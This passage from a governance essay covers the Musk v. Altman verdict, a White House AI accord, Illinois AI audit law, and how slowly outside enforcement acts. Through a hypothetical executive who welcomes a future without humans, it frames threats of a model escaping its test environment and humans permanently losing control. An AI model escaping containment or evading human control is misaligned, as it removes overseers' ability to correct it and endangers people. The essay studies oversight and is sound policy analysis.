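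Free Press Journal reported that Musk wanted the court to award $150 billion in damages, undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and remove Altman from its leadership. No other outside action against OpenAI described here has targeted a chief executive so directly.

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

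Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. He filed in August 2024, so the cut-off dates for those claims were August 2021 and August 2022. A third claim, apparently the one against Microsoft, had a cut-off of November 2021. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed that he had sued too late.

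The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. The case also left open whether a judge would remove a chief executive at a donor's request.

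Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested the appeal might be difficult to win. It is unclear whether he has filed. His company xAI has a separate appeal before that court over allegations that OpenAI stole trade secrets about data centres.

Deadlines like these make gradual change hard to challenge. Suppose a chief executive moves a charity away from its purpose in six small steps, one a year. A donor who sues after the second step has too little evidence to win, but if she waits until the sixth, when she can prove a pattern, she may be too late to sue over the steps that mattered most. Attorneys general can wait longer, since California gives its own ten years to enforce a charitable trust. Musk's defeat does not stop either state from bringing a case.

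### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

Outside auditors could notice a problem before anyone has to sue. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
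2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they uncover.

The fourth layer could help directors who suspect that a chief executive is filtering what they hear. But the accord does not require auditors to report directly to the committee, and it does not specify which auditors count as independent or what they must test. Companies may keep the audit results secret.

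Nobody can enforce the accord either. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". At SpaceX, which owns xAI, an independent committee could receive an alarming report about Elon Musk and still have no power to dismiss him.

Illinois will require some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. No other state requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) says the audits apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

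The company must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the law, how well its internal controls work and where it has departed from the requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. The text on the Illinois General Assembly website requires the lead auditor to sign the report and disclose any conflicts of interest.

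Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for penalties under the Illinois law, and the law gives nobody a right to have a chief executive removed. It penalises a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would cover an executive who told the public that a cancelled test had taken place. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue.

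### What an audit can show about an executive's ends

Suppose an auditor examines 200 safety procedures at Gray's company and finds that his staff followed every one. She gets the same result at the company run by Lena, who wants humans to stay in control. The directors therefore cannot tell from a passed audit which kind of executive they have.

The auditor checks whether a company does what it has promised, and Gray has some say over the promises. His framework might give the chief executive the final decision on shutting down a dangerous model. A good auditor would confirm that everyone understood this rule and was trained to follow it, but would have no reason to ask what the chief executive would decide.

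The auditor could still help Gray's directors by showing them where he has discretion. The Illinois audit covers how the company designates and empowers the senior people who carry out its framework, so her report might reveal that only Gray can order a shutdown. The directors could then move that power to a committee without determining what Gray believes.

Lawmakers probably should not ask auditors to assess executives' aims as well. TechNet, an industry group, already objects that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That complaint seems exaggerated when auditors are checking whether a company followed its own framework, but it would be fair if they had to judge whether a chief executive secretly hoped for AI successors.

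### Slow enforcement and discipline in advance

Critics can say that all this takes too long for an industry in which a model may escape its test environment on a Friday:

| Outside action | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring | Just over a year |
| *Musk v. Altman*, from filing to verdict | About 21 months |
| California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack | About four months from attack to filing |
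| Illinois audits | Almost 18 months from signing to the start date |

The attack lasted a weekend, and OpenAI's staff reversed Altman's dismissal in five days. If a chief executive's decision caused humans to permanently lose control of a model, a court judgment two years later would come too late to help.

Two cases offer decent evidence that enforcement has most of its effect before trial. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. It dropped that plan in 2025, without a court order, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Meta abandoned its share plan in 2017 shortly before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

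However, both companies wanted to complete a deal, and a lawsuit could have delayed it. Gray does not need any state's permission to keep his job, and he usually does not need it to launch a model. Fines will not deter him much either. If breaking the framework to launch two months early would bring in $400 million, a $1 million penalty in Illinois would not change his decision even if he were certain to be caught.

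Directors may worry more about publicity than about penalties. Musk lost his lawsuit, but it led Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati to testify under oath, and much of what the public knows about OpenAI's 2023 crisis comes from their testimony. Directors who expect a lawyer to read out their messages have a reason to ask awkward questions and record the answers. They also have a reason to set their messages to delete automatically, as people involved in Cloudflare's restructuring did.

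The prospect of a trial restrains Gray's directors much more than it restrains Gray. The directors would be embarrassed to explain in court why they had ignored the recording. Gray sincerely thinks a future without humans would be good, and if he brought it about, nobody would be left to try him.

Courts can move quickly when a plaintiff knows what is coming and can point to a rule against it. The day after the trusts sued in the Tata dispute, the judge ruled on the request to stop a board meeting. Outsiders are therefore most useful for protecting the board's power from slower attacks, such as a change to the Foundation's stock, of which California would get three weeks' notice. The state could extend that protection by asking for the same notice before the Foundation replaces the chair of its safety committee.
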